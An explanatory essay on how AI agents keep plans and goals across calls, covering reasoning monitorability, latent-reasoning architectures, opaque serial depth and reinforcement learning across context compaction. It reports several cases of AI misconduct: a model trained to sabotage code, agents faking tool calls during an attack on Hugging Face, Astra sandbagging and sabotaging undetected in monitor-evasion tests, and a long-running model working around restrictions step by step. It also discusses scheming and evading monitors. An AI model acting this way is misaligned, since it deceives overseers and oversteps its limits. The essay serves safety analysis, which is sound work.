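The plans in these experiments are short. The planned rhyme first appeared six words before the model wrote it, and the arithmetic required two intermediate results. A model can look back at activations from earlier in the same text, so a silent plan may last for much of a call. But the model can't silently revise the plan many times, because each revision uses up layers. Anthropic likewise describes this silent workspace as limited to a single pass through the network, unless the model writes its thoughts down.

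A silent plan can also reappear in the next call if the harness sends the same text again, because the model then recomputes the activations that contained it. If compaction has replaced that text with a summary, the plan is lost unless the summary happens to lead the model to form it again.

A simple intention needs much less computation than a plan. Anthropic examined a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. The patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active as the model began to respond to ordinary programming requests, even when its output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing similar. The sabotaging model doesn't need a note to preserve its intention, because its weights can produce the intention again in every call.

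The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and on every model at least 30% of the factual replacements failed. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

People who can read an agent's reasoning may learn of a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. First, a model can't complete hard enough tasks without reasoning in text. Second, models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks, and some of that text has revealed bad intentions in phrases such as "Let's hack". The first reason is stronger because a model could lose the habit of writing out its reasoning or learn to suppress it.

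Even on a hard task, though, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. The records agent needs a lot of text to put 60 tables in order, but hardly any to decide to keep an administrator password. Reading its reasoning is therefore more likely to expose an elaborate scheme, such as evading a monitor for several weeks, than a simple preference it acts on whenever it can.

Training could also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers greatly scale up training that rewards only correct final answers, models may drift away from readable English. If developers instead reward reasoning for looking safe, models may learn to write safe-looking text that no longer reflects how they decide. Models designed to reason in their activations could have no need to write their reasoning out.

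This makes it hard to decide who should see the reasoning. Showing it to users would let them report problems, but it would also pressure developers to make it look respectable. Hiding it may help keep it honest, but users would then be unable to check it. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend either option.

Developers can at least track whether the reasoning text is getting worse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable language model rate the text's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the output). Both measures are approximate, and a high score for one call doesn't show what an agent is doing over a long run. An agent might reason its way to a plan in call 3 and still be following it in call 200, where the reasoning covers only the next command. A monitor that read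 only call 200 could find the reasoning clear and complete without detecting the plan behind the command.

### Whether longer reasoning scatters errors

More reasoning could make a model pursue a wrong goal more consistently, or just give it more opportunities to go astray. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by giving models the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

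error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from mistakes that are the same in every attempt, and variance comes from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is defined as variance / error, so a model scores 0 if it always fails in the same way and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

If an agent's code passes a single coding test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore p. An agent that fails the test in every run scores 0, and one that passes in six runs out of ten scores 0.6.

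Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

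Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

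Another result from the study suggests that length isn't the cause. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may instead reason for longer on attempts where they are already unsure. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter much more, with variance falling in proportion to the number of answers averaged. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, but it could draft several plans and compare them before acting.

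The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so their errors are little evidence of whether a very capable system would aim for the wrong target.

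Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure of incoherence compares separate attempts at the same task. Suppose the records agent adopts a different wrong aim in each of ten runs and pursues it for 300 calls. Its errors would vary from run to run, so it would score as highly incoherent even though each run was consistent.

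In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors accepted much of this point, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said the study hadn't examined whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. In a longer defence, a commenter on RobertM's post nevertheless argues that a goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would be inconsistent over time as well as between instances, and cites the results on length. Those results also compare separate runs, so they don't support the claim about time. The experiments on self-conditioning and inherited drift suggest that errors within one transcript are often related.

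The study is more useful as evidence about goals in the weights. A strong tendency to steer towards some unwanted outcome should produce similar errors across runs, but these models' errors on long tasks mostly varied. That counts against such a tendency in models from the summer of 2025, at least on tasks with a known right answer. But a model that only rarely pursued an unwanted outcome could still do well on a science exam.

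### What still has to reach the next call

In Rajasekaran's later harness, the generator decided for itself how to divide the work. Other kinds of planning can happen within a call, such as choosing the order of tasks, rejecting a bad approach and working out what to test. A later call can repeat this planning if it has the same information, though this uses extra tokens.

Planning inside a single call can't recover information that has disappeared. If the manager asked the records agent on Monday to leave the billing tables alone until an audit was over, the agent can't work that out on Thursday unless the transcript, a note or a file preserves the request. The same is true of earlier choices that could reasonably have gone either way. A better planner may need fewer instructions about how to do the work, but it still needs to know what the user wants, what it must leave alone and what it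 has already promised.

An objective the model adopts while reasoning might never appear in the agent's notes. When a provider keeps earlier reasoning in context by default, the objective could still reach the next call inside an encrypted block.

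## Hidden state in place of readable text

A provider can decrypt encrypted reasoning and read it. Researchers have also built language models that pass on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, at points where today's agents pass on words. These vectors cannot be decrypted into sentences. If a long run relied on them, an objective could last from one call to the next without appearing in any transcript or note.

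Ordinary transformers also compute vectors, including those in the key-value cache. But the newer designs can run a longer chain of computation before it has to pass through a word, and some keep the result for longer.

### Three designs

All three designs repeat an update of the form

h_next = F(h, x)

where h is the hidden state, x is the input and F is a function learned in training. They differ in what h contains and when the update happens.

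Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". When an ordinary model reduces its last layer's vector to a single token, it discards whatever else the vector represented, such as other plausible next steps, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out. Coconut skips the choice of a word:

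1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It computes the last layer's vector for the latest position.
3. It uses that vector, in place of a word, as the input for the next position.
4. After a fixed number of these steps, another marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the rest of its reasoning or its answer.

The model is first trained on reasoning written in words. Each later stage replaces one more written step with vectors and scores the model only on its predictions of the remaining text, so the vectors can hold anything that improves those predictions.

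Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using puzzles that required a chain of up to six logical links. The version that reasoned in words often invented links or followed a chain to the wrong target, while Coconut became more accurate as it used more vectors. The researchers claim an advantage only on certain logic problems that require a lot of search. *MIRAGE* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate phones. These agents take a screenshot, an instruction and the history so far, and output an action on the screen.

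A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, still writes in words but does more computation between them by running a block of its layers several times before it outputs each token. Here h is the block's output, which is fed back into the block. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat its block any number of times. It averaged 32 loops in training and could make effective use of 64 afterwards. The paper's conclusion calls the work a proof of concept, with only one model trained at scale. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), looping takes up no extra room in the context window, whereas written reasoning and Coconut both take up more as they continue.

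Memory modules are meant to retain what a model read long ago. *Titans* (2025) combines attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a small neural network whose parameters change as the model reads. The module tries to recall associations in the text, and the gradient of its error, which shows how its parameters should change, serves as a measure of surprise. In simplified form,

M_next = (1 − α)M + ηS − λg

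where M is the module's parameters, g is the gradient, S is the previous change, α sets how much the module forgets, and η and λ are step sizes. If the agent moving a company's records had read 40 tables with the same date format, another such table would barely change its memory, but a table with a new format would change it more. The ηS term, called momentum, keeps the memory changing for a while after a surprise. *Decision Titan* (2026) explains that the input controls forgetting and momentum, so the model can learn when to retain more.

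These parameters change during use, but the module works as temporary state. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, calls the process "test time memorization" because typically nothing learned carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. *Decision Titan* reports that the Titans design improved on an earlier one in tests of finding a fact in a long text. But *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the original results hard to reproduce because the Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

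### How much a vector can hold

A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has 2¹⁷ entries, so one token carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has room for

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

or about 7,700 times as much. An order for copying 60 tables takes log₂(60!), or about 272 bits. Text would need at least 16 tokens to convey it, while the vector has room for more than 400 such orders.

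But a model may use very little of that capacity. To use it, the layers that read the vector have to distinguish it from similar vectors, and training may teach them to respond to only a few broad features. Hao and colleagues think that Coconut's vectors hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore branches in parallel and drop the bad ones later. That need not take much information, since a ranking of eight known options takes about 15 bits and would fit in a single token. *The Weight of Silence* makes a causal case for "weights over the scratchpad" in its chess model, which would mean that the model relied on the vectors less than its design suggests.

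Text can also carry more information than comparing one token with one vector suggests. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning can carry forward up to 85,000 bits. Any transformer can attend to thousands of its own earlier vectors, so capacity alone doesn't distinguish the new designs from the old.

### How long the model can think without words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a better measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) specifies what should count as readable. For an output to count, the model must have learned to produce it from material that people can understand, and developers must not have added a new kind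 of output or turned the old tokens into a code for something else.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The logarithms appear because a computer can add n numbers in pairs, which takes about log₂ n rounds. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Their rules give the following figures for different ways of using that model.

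| Arrangement | Longest chain of hidden operations |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning of any length | 6,880 |
| The same, with text summaries, text notes and messages to other agents | 6,880 |
| All 80 layers run four times for each token | About 27,500 |
| 100 Coconut steps in a row | 688,000 |
| An unreadable memory passed through 300 calls, with one pass through the layers per call | About 2.1 million |

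The second row describes most current agents. However long the run, each result must be written as text to reach the next call. Codex may be an exception. If the encrypted item in its compacted transcripts contains activations, each compaction could lengthen the hidden chain.

A model can also write ordinary text while its main reasoning happens in hidden state. Sheffield and colleagues discuss the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design that passes hidden state forward along with its tokens. The model's depth keeps growing across the whole context window, even though it produces a readable token at every step.

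A low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. Sheffield and colleagues count garbled reasoning as readable if it developed through ordinary training, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training starts. The result can also depend heavily on whether a model's intermediate results count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines a stretch of text over several passes. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the intermediate results count as unreadable, but 1.1 times if they count as readable.

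### An objective without a note

Serial depth measures how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but a long-term goal also has to persist. A looped model passes nothing extra from one token to the next, so looping lets it plan more at each token without adding anywhere to store the plan. Coconut's vectors can influence the rest of the call, but they are lost if the harness forwards only text to the next one. A Titans-style memory could last much longer if a developer preserved it between calls.

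Even then, someone with the complete text could usually rebuild the hidden state, as with the key-value cache, so the state matters most when the text is gone. Suppose the harness compacts the records agent's transcript but leaves its memory module unchanged. The summary may omit the agent's remark that it should keep administrator access, while the module retains some trace of it.

That trace would avoid several obstacles that a written objective faces. A summary couldn't paraphrase it, the model wouldn't have to search for it, and a reviewer couldn't delete it from the notes. But the module could still forget it. If the module lost a constant 0.1% of its contents with each token, about 14% of the original trace would remain after 2,000 tokens and practically nothing after 20,000. A model could keep the trace longer by learning to forget less when something important was in memory, or by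 restoring the trace each time it acted on it.

A memory module would be harder to edit than a text file, where a person can delete a single line. The module stores many things in the same parameters, so removing one objective may damage other memories. Clearing the whole module is easy, but if it also held the manager's request to leave the billing tables alone until the audit was over, the agent would lose that too, and nobody would have a list of what was lost.

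A hidden memory is also tied to the model that made it. A new model can read its predecessor's notes, but it probably couldn't interpret its predecessor's vectors. Replacing the model could therefore end an objective that would have survived in a text file.

The designs would allow all of this. The experiments on Coconut, Huginn and Titans tested reasoning and recall, and none showed a model keeping an objective of its own in hidden state.

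### Testing what the state contains

Hao and colleagues describe two ways to examine a Coconut vector. The first applies the model's usual word-choosing step to the vector to see which words it favours, although the model never learned to produce words at that point. The second ends latent mode early and lets the model continue in text. They used the second method to follow the model's search through a logic puzzle, checking which steps it wrote after one vector, after two, and so on. The text shows what the model does next with the vector, but the vector may hold more than that.

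Another method trains a model to describe activations in words. Sheffield and colleagues warn that strongly rewarding these descriptions for carrying as much information as possible may turn them into a code that only looks like language. Anthropic's method for reading Claude's silent plans finds only single-token concepts, so it would miss a plan such as "Keep access until the audit is over".

Developers could test whether the hidden memory affects behaviour without decoding it. They could copy the records agent in the middle of a run, clear the hidden memory of one copy, give both the same text and run each many times. If the copy with its memory intact looked for administrator passwords more often, the memory must have made the difference. They could also move the memory into an agent working on a different task, to see whether that agent then looked for passwords more often too. These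 tests would work only for behaviour that someone had thought to measure.

### The case for each

Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain of reasoning are there for fluency and contribute little to the answer, yet a model uses about as much computation on each of them as on the few that need planning. Reasoning in vectors can therefore take far fewer steps.

Looping mainly saves memory. A model with 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, and it has half as many layers to store. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. Those savings must depend on what the researchers compared, because running 100 layers twice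 takes about as much arithmetic as running 200 layers once.

Hidden reasoning also has practical costs. To train Coconut with n vectors, Hao and colleagues had to run the model n + 1 times in sequence, which is hard to speed up with parallel hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* adds that models learn to reason in words partly by reading people who do so, and there is no comparable body of human vectors to learn from. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model passes on in its own vectors.)

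The case for text is that people and weaker models can check it. *What is neuralese?* notes that people may trust the weaker models more than the model being checked. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

In that incident, the agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield's, argues that with extensive hidden reasoning, they could have planned an elaborate false record without the planning showing up in what they wrote. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the post that quotes him, guesses that twice GPT-4's depth wouldn't be enough for a robust plan of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

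### GPT-6 Astra

According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the technology publication The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would use recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied, without mentioning loops, that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

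That is close to a confirmation, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a description of the design. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, doesn't mention the architecture. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that some reporting suggested a looped transformer. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports third-hand that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

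No frontier developer is known to have said that it deploys Coconut-style feedback or a Titans-style memory. The nearest case is Kimi K3, a leading model with public weights. It uses Gated DeltaNets, layers that keep a running state as they read, and Sheffield and colleagues find its extra depth somewhat concerning.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much any looping contributes to Astra's abilities, but the model can do a lot without writing down its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the limit for earlier models at tasks that take a person about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra completes half the time at 15 to 40 minutes of human work. This estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

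A factor of two in depth may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. Earlier experiments with open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do silently. If that held for loops too, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about six. The researchers weren't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection. Experts in the theory of circuits told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

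According to the launch statement, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, and saw no sign of messages hidden in Astra's reasoning.

Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more capable models rather than changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could be a significant cause. Both could be right, because a larger ordinary model also does more computation per token. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, though a model that computes more per token may need to write less.

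Several critics worry more about later models than about Astra. A developer could train a model with a few loops and increase the number afterwards, which isn't possible with ordinary layers. Loop counts in published models aren't yet rising. Huginn used an average of 32 loops. Of the later models, Ouro used four and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. These figures come from a literature summary that the Astra post's author had an AI model write, and the author hadn't read most of the papers. Neither Astra's loop count nor the maximum it could usefully run is public.

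## Training on runs that span many calls

Whether an agent passes on readable notes or hidden vectors, the model has to learn what is worth keeping. Nobody can list in advance what it should keep for every job, so developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training episode is the stretch of behaviour that one reward covers, and it can include hundreds of calls even though each call is stateless.

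### One reward for many calls

With xₖ and yₖ again standing for the input and output of call k, let R be the reward at the end of a run of n calls. The probability of the whole run is a product of the model's probabilities for its outputs and the probabilities of whatever the tools return. Only the model's part depends on the weights θ, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The policy gradient, which is the direction to move the weights in order to raise the average reward J, is therefore

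∇J = E[ R × (∇ log P(y₁ | x₁; θ) + … + ∇ log P(yₙ | xₙ; θ)) ]

where E means the average over many runs. Each term needs only the input and output of one call, and the training software has both on record. The terms have nothing in common except R, which the software multiplies into all of them once the run is over. The model itself doesn't have to remember anything for this to work.

A note is part of some output yₖ, so writing it is an action like any other and gets credit when the run goes well. The same is true of writing a summary to replace an overlong transcript, as Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. Their gradient has one set of terms for tool use and another for summaries, and the same final reward multiplies both.

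### A note at call 3

Suppose the agent moving a company's records discovers at call 3 that the old database stores dates in two formats. It may or may not write this down. At call 400 it converts an archive where the difference matters, and the run succeeds 90% of the time with the note and 50% of the time without it. If the model writes the note with probability p, its average reward is

J = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

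J increases with p at a rate of 0.4, so training makes the note more likely. The software usually subtracts the average reward from R first. If p is one half, that average is 0.7, so a success counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7. Runs with the note then average 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.2, and runs without it average −0.2.

If the episode instead ends at call 100, J no longer depends on p, because the date formats don't matter until call 400. If the reward also penalises wasted time, training will slightly discourage writing the note. The model might still learn the habit from notes that are useful sooner, and carry it over to longer runs.

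Even in the longer episode the signal is noisy, because R also multiplies the terms for 399 other calls, most of which had nothing to do with dates. If the note raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, about nine runs of each kind would show the difference at two standard errors. If it raised the rate only to 52%, it would take about 5,000 of each.

### Learning to rewrite a memory

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained a model in this way to answer questions about documents far too long for its 8,000-token window. In each call, the model receives the question, the next 5,000 tokens of the document and a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. In a last call, it answers from the memory alone. Only that answer gets a score, which the software applies to every earlier call.

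The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long, or roughly 12 chunks. On documents of 3.5 million tokens, or about 700 chunks, the larger of the two trained models still answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 80% at 7,000 tokens. To use facts from near the start, the model had to preserve them through nearly 700 rewrites. The task favors the method, though, because the model sees the question in every call and so knows what to look for, whereas the records agent can't know at call 3 what information it will need at call 400.

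In *MEM1*, by Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), the model keeps its memory and reasoning together in an "internal state". After each search, it writes down what it knows and what it plans to do next, and the harness deletes the older material. Zhou and colleagues rewarded good memory indirectly, by rewarding correct answers to tasks that the model could complete only if it had kept the right information. The model trained on pairs of questions and then handled bundles of up to 16, where it scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size without this training.

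To compute the gradient, Zhou and colleagues join the whole run into one long sequence and, for each token, mask whatever wasn't in the model's context when it generated that token. Lu and colleagues object that nobody knows whether this works once the joined sequence exceeds the model's reliable window. Their own method treats the text between two summaries as a separate training example, so no example has to be longer than the window. It raised success by 14 percentage points on a hard search benchmark and by 3.2 on a set of synthetic tool-use tasks. The search agent improved further when allowed more summaries than it ever had in training.

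### A larger window or several windows

Long-context training, a different remedy, teaches a model to use more text within one call, so the harness can delay or avoid compaction. It doesn't teach the model to write a good summary or to continue from one. Models can also fail at lengths within their advertised window. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with an advertised window of a million tokens fell from 60% correct at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. Yu and colleagues had trained their own model on questions built the same way as the test, which favors it in the comparison, but that doesn't easily explain the Qwen model's score of zero.

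*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on one model, GLM-4.5-Air. One version was trained in a single 160,000-token window. The other had an 80,000-token window but could compact up to three times in each run. The table gives the percentage of coding tasks each version solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, with compaction | SWE-bench Verified, one long window | Terminal-Bench 2.0, with compaction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one long window |
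|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8 | 59.5 | 21.3 | 20.6 |
| One 160,000-token window | 62.8 | 64.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Across compactions | 66.4 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 24.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, each version did better than the other under the conditions it was trained for. On Terminal-Bench, the version trained across compactions did better under both conditions. It was also trained on runs of up to 320,000 tokens in total, twice the other's limit, so part of its lead may come from longer episodes rather than from compaction. With a smaller model, Li and colleagues found that ordinary training in one window could make an agent worse at continuing from summaries. Its score fell from 52.5% to 48.2% when they switched compaction on.

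### Working out which summary mattered

Li and colleagues also measured how much depends on the summary. They kept the same model doing the work and let different models write its summaries, and the share of tasks solved ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. A shared reward should improve summaries, then, but it needs care. If the software treats each stretch between compactions as a separate example and attaches the final reward to the end of each, an early summary looks as if it came just before the success. Li and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the credit of earlier stretches:

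corrected credit = cᴺ × original credit

N is the number of tokens the model generated after that stretch, and c is slightly below 1. If c were 0.99999 and the model wrote another 200,000 tokens, the stretch would keep about 14% of its credit. Without the correction, the model solved 63.0% of the SWE-bench tasks instead of 66.4%. The discount slows the model's learning about what to write in early notes, so a distant payoff can have little effect on training even when it falls inside the episode.

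Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. They reason that a good summary should leave the agent acting as it would have acted with the full transcript. After each compaction, the software takes every token the agent writes and computes the model's probabilities twice, once given the summary and once given the original history. D is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and training maximises

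average of (R − w × D)

where w sets the weight of the second part. The summary gets credit for a low D, and the actions after it get a push towards what the full history would have made likely. On a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this solved 4.6 percentage points more search tasks and 4.3 points more coding tasks than training on the final reward alone. D covers only the stretch up to the next compaction, however. The note about date formats would affect D only if the agent met the dates before then.

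### Developers' accounts

The first prominent model trained this way was OpenAI's GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and reports internal runs of more than 24 hours. The model solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, but it also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain can't all be credited to compaction. OpenAI didn't disclose the reward or the length of the training episodes.

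Cursor, which makes a code editor, has disclosed more about its Composer models. Cassano and Rush report in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward applies to every token the model produces in a chain of calls, including its own summaries. The trained model needs little more instruction than a request to summarise the conversation. Its summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while a carefully written prompt of several thousand tokens led to summaries of more than 5,000. On Cursor's internal benchmark, the trained model's summaries also halved the performance loss caused by compaction.

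Cassano and Rush print one of these summaries. After working for 170 turns to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor, Composer summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary opens with the user's goal, lists what works and what is still broken, and offers suggestions to "the next assistant". Anyone who can read code could follow it, though the reward didn't require that. A summary in private shorthand would have earned just as much if later calls could use it. So far, training doesn't seem to have consistently made summaries shorter or longer. In Li and colleagues' training, summaries grew longer and more detailed, and developers have since used their method in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

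### Requests that the reward ignores

A reward given at the end of a run reinforces remembering a detail only if that detail affects the score. Suppose the manager asks the records agent to leave the billing tables alone until an audit is over, but the training reward checks only whether the records arrive intact. A summary that drops the request scores as well as one that keeps it, and perhaps better, because the agent can finish sooner. Training on such episodes could produce an agent that remembers file paths very well but is careless about limits on what it may do.

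Harness design can reduce this problem. Lu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues restore the original instructions word for word after every compaction, so a limit stated at the start is kept even if the summary omits it. Li and colleagues keep the standing instructions but replace the user's message with the summary, in which they prompt the model to include the original goal. In all three designs, whether a correction the user sends partway through the run is kept depends mostly on the summary.

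The extra term used by Jiang and colleagues would help if the agent reached the billing tables soon after compaction, because an agent that had lost the request would act differently from one that still had it. But D measures only faithfulness to the earlier behaviour, not its quality. If the full transcript had already led the agent to collect administrator passwords, a summary that preserved this tendency would score better on D than one that lost it.

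### Whether short episodes teach short goals

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks the length of training episodes is a reason for some optimism. Speaking for himself in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in June 2026, he accepted that developers might accidentally train models to deceive. But he said they won't train on year-long runs and will perhaps use "a week or a month at most". By default, he therefore expects a model that takes whatever opportunities it finds to get a high score by the end of that period. He argued that taking over the world makes sense only for a goal with a much longer horizon. He granted that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and he has no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't expect it by default.

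Much of this follows from how the gradient is computed. An action that helps only after the episode ends gets no credit for that benefit, like the note in the 100-call episode. If the action uses time or effort that the reward penalises, training makes it less likely. A model that regularly accepted a lower score this week for an advantage next year should lose that tendency.

But training doesn't select against a tendency that leaves the reward unchanged. Joseph Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how goals that reach past the episode might arise. Misgeneralization, which left the maze agent preferring a colour to a shape, can also affect how far ahead a goal reaches. If the records agent is rewarded for well-organised tables, the goals "keep the tables in order until the job is done" and "keep them in order for next year's audit" may lead to identical behaviour in every episode and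 so earn the same reward.

Developers can try to separate the two by building episodes in which they conflict, for example by letting the agent make the audit easier at the expense of the current job. Whether this works depends partly on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far a model's reward can fall below the maximum without training changing the model. Suppose a preference for easy audits lowers the success rate from 50% to 49%. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 20,000 runs with the preference and 20,000 without it. Training could leave such a preference in place for a long time.

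Carlsmith also considers models that understand how training works. A model that already had a long-term goal might realise that a low score would lead to changes in its weights, and pursue reward to protect the goal. It would then score as well as a model that cared only about the score, so training would no longer penalise its goal. Carlsmith isn't sure that this is the obvious strategy for such a model, though many people treat it as one. The strategy also requires that the goal exist before the model starts protecting it, or that training produce the goal and the strategy together by chance.

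Statelessness weakens Shah's argument in one respect. Unless a call's input shows how much of the run has passed, the fiftieth call of a 100-call training episode may look just like the fiftieth call of a run that lasts for months. A model can learn to pursue only the score at the end of the episode if it can detect roughly where the end is, but many of the habits it learns will apply wherever the input looks familiar. The model trained by Yu and colleagues kept maintaining its memory over more than 50 times as many calls as it had trained on, probably because each call looked much like the last. This shows that behaviour learned in short episodes can continue in much longer runs, but it is only weak evidence about how goals would generalise, because maintaining memory is a skill and not a goal.

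Episodes are also likely to get longer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes plans to use longer-term training signals, and Cursor expects user feedback, which now arrives within an hour, to come every few hours or less often as agents take on longer jobs. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares only about the current episode becomes less reassuring as the episode grows, since it may pretend to be harmless throughout the episode to avoid being stopped. A month-long episode would leave room for a lot of such planning. Shah's prediction about what ordinary training produces by default still seems the better supported of the two possibilities, because the gradient favours short-term reward and does not select for longer-term aims, even if it does not select against them.

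### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods, and that had earlier disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for ways around it, sometimes for an hour or more. In some cases it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together did something its users hadn't allowed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents.

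OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After the company trained the new model to remember them better, it "remained aligned through longer rollouts". One would expect this if earlier training had given little credit for remembering limits, although OpenAI doesn't say so. It also gives no figures, and it made other changes at about the same time, including adding a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. In a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. That report covers the monitored internal use of this model, not the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier.

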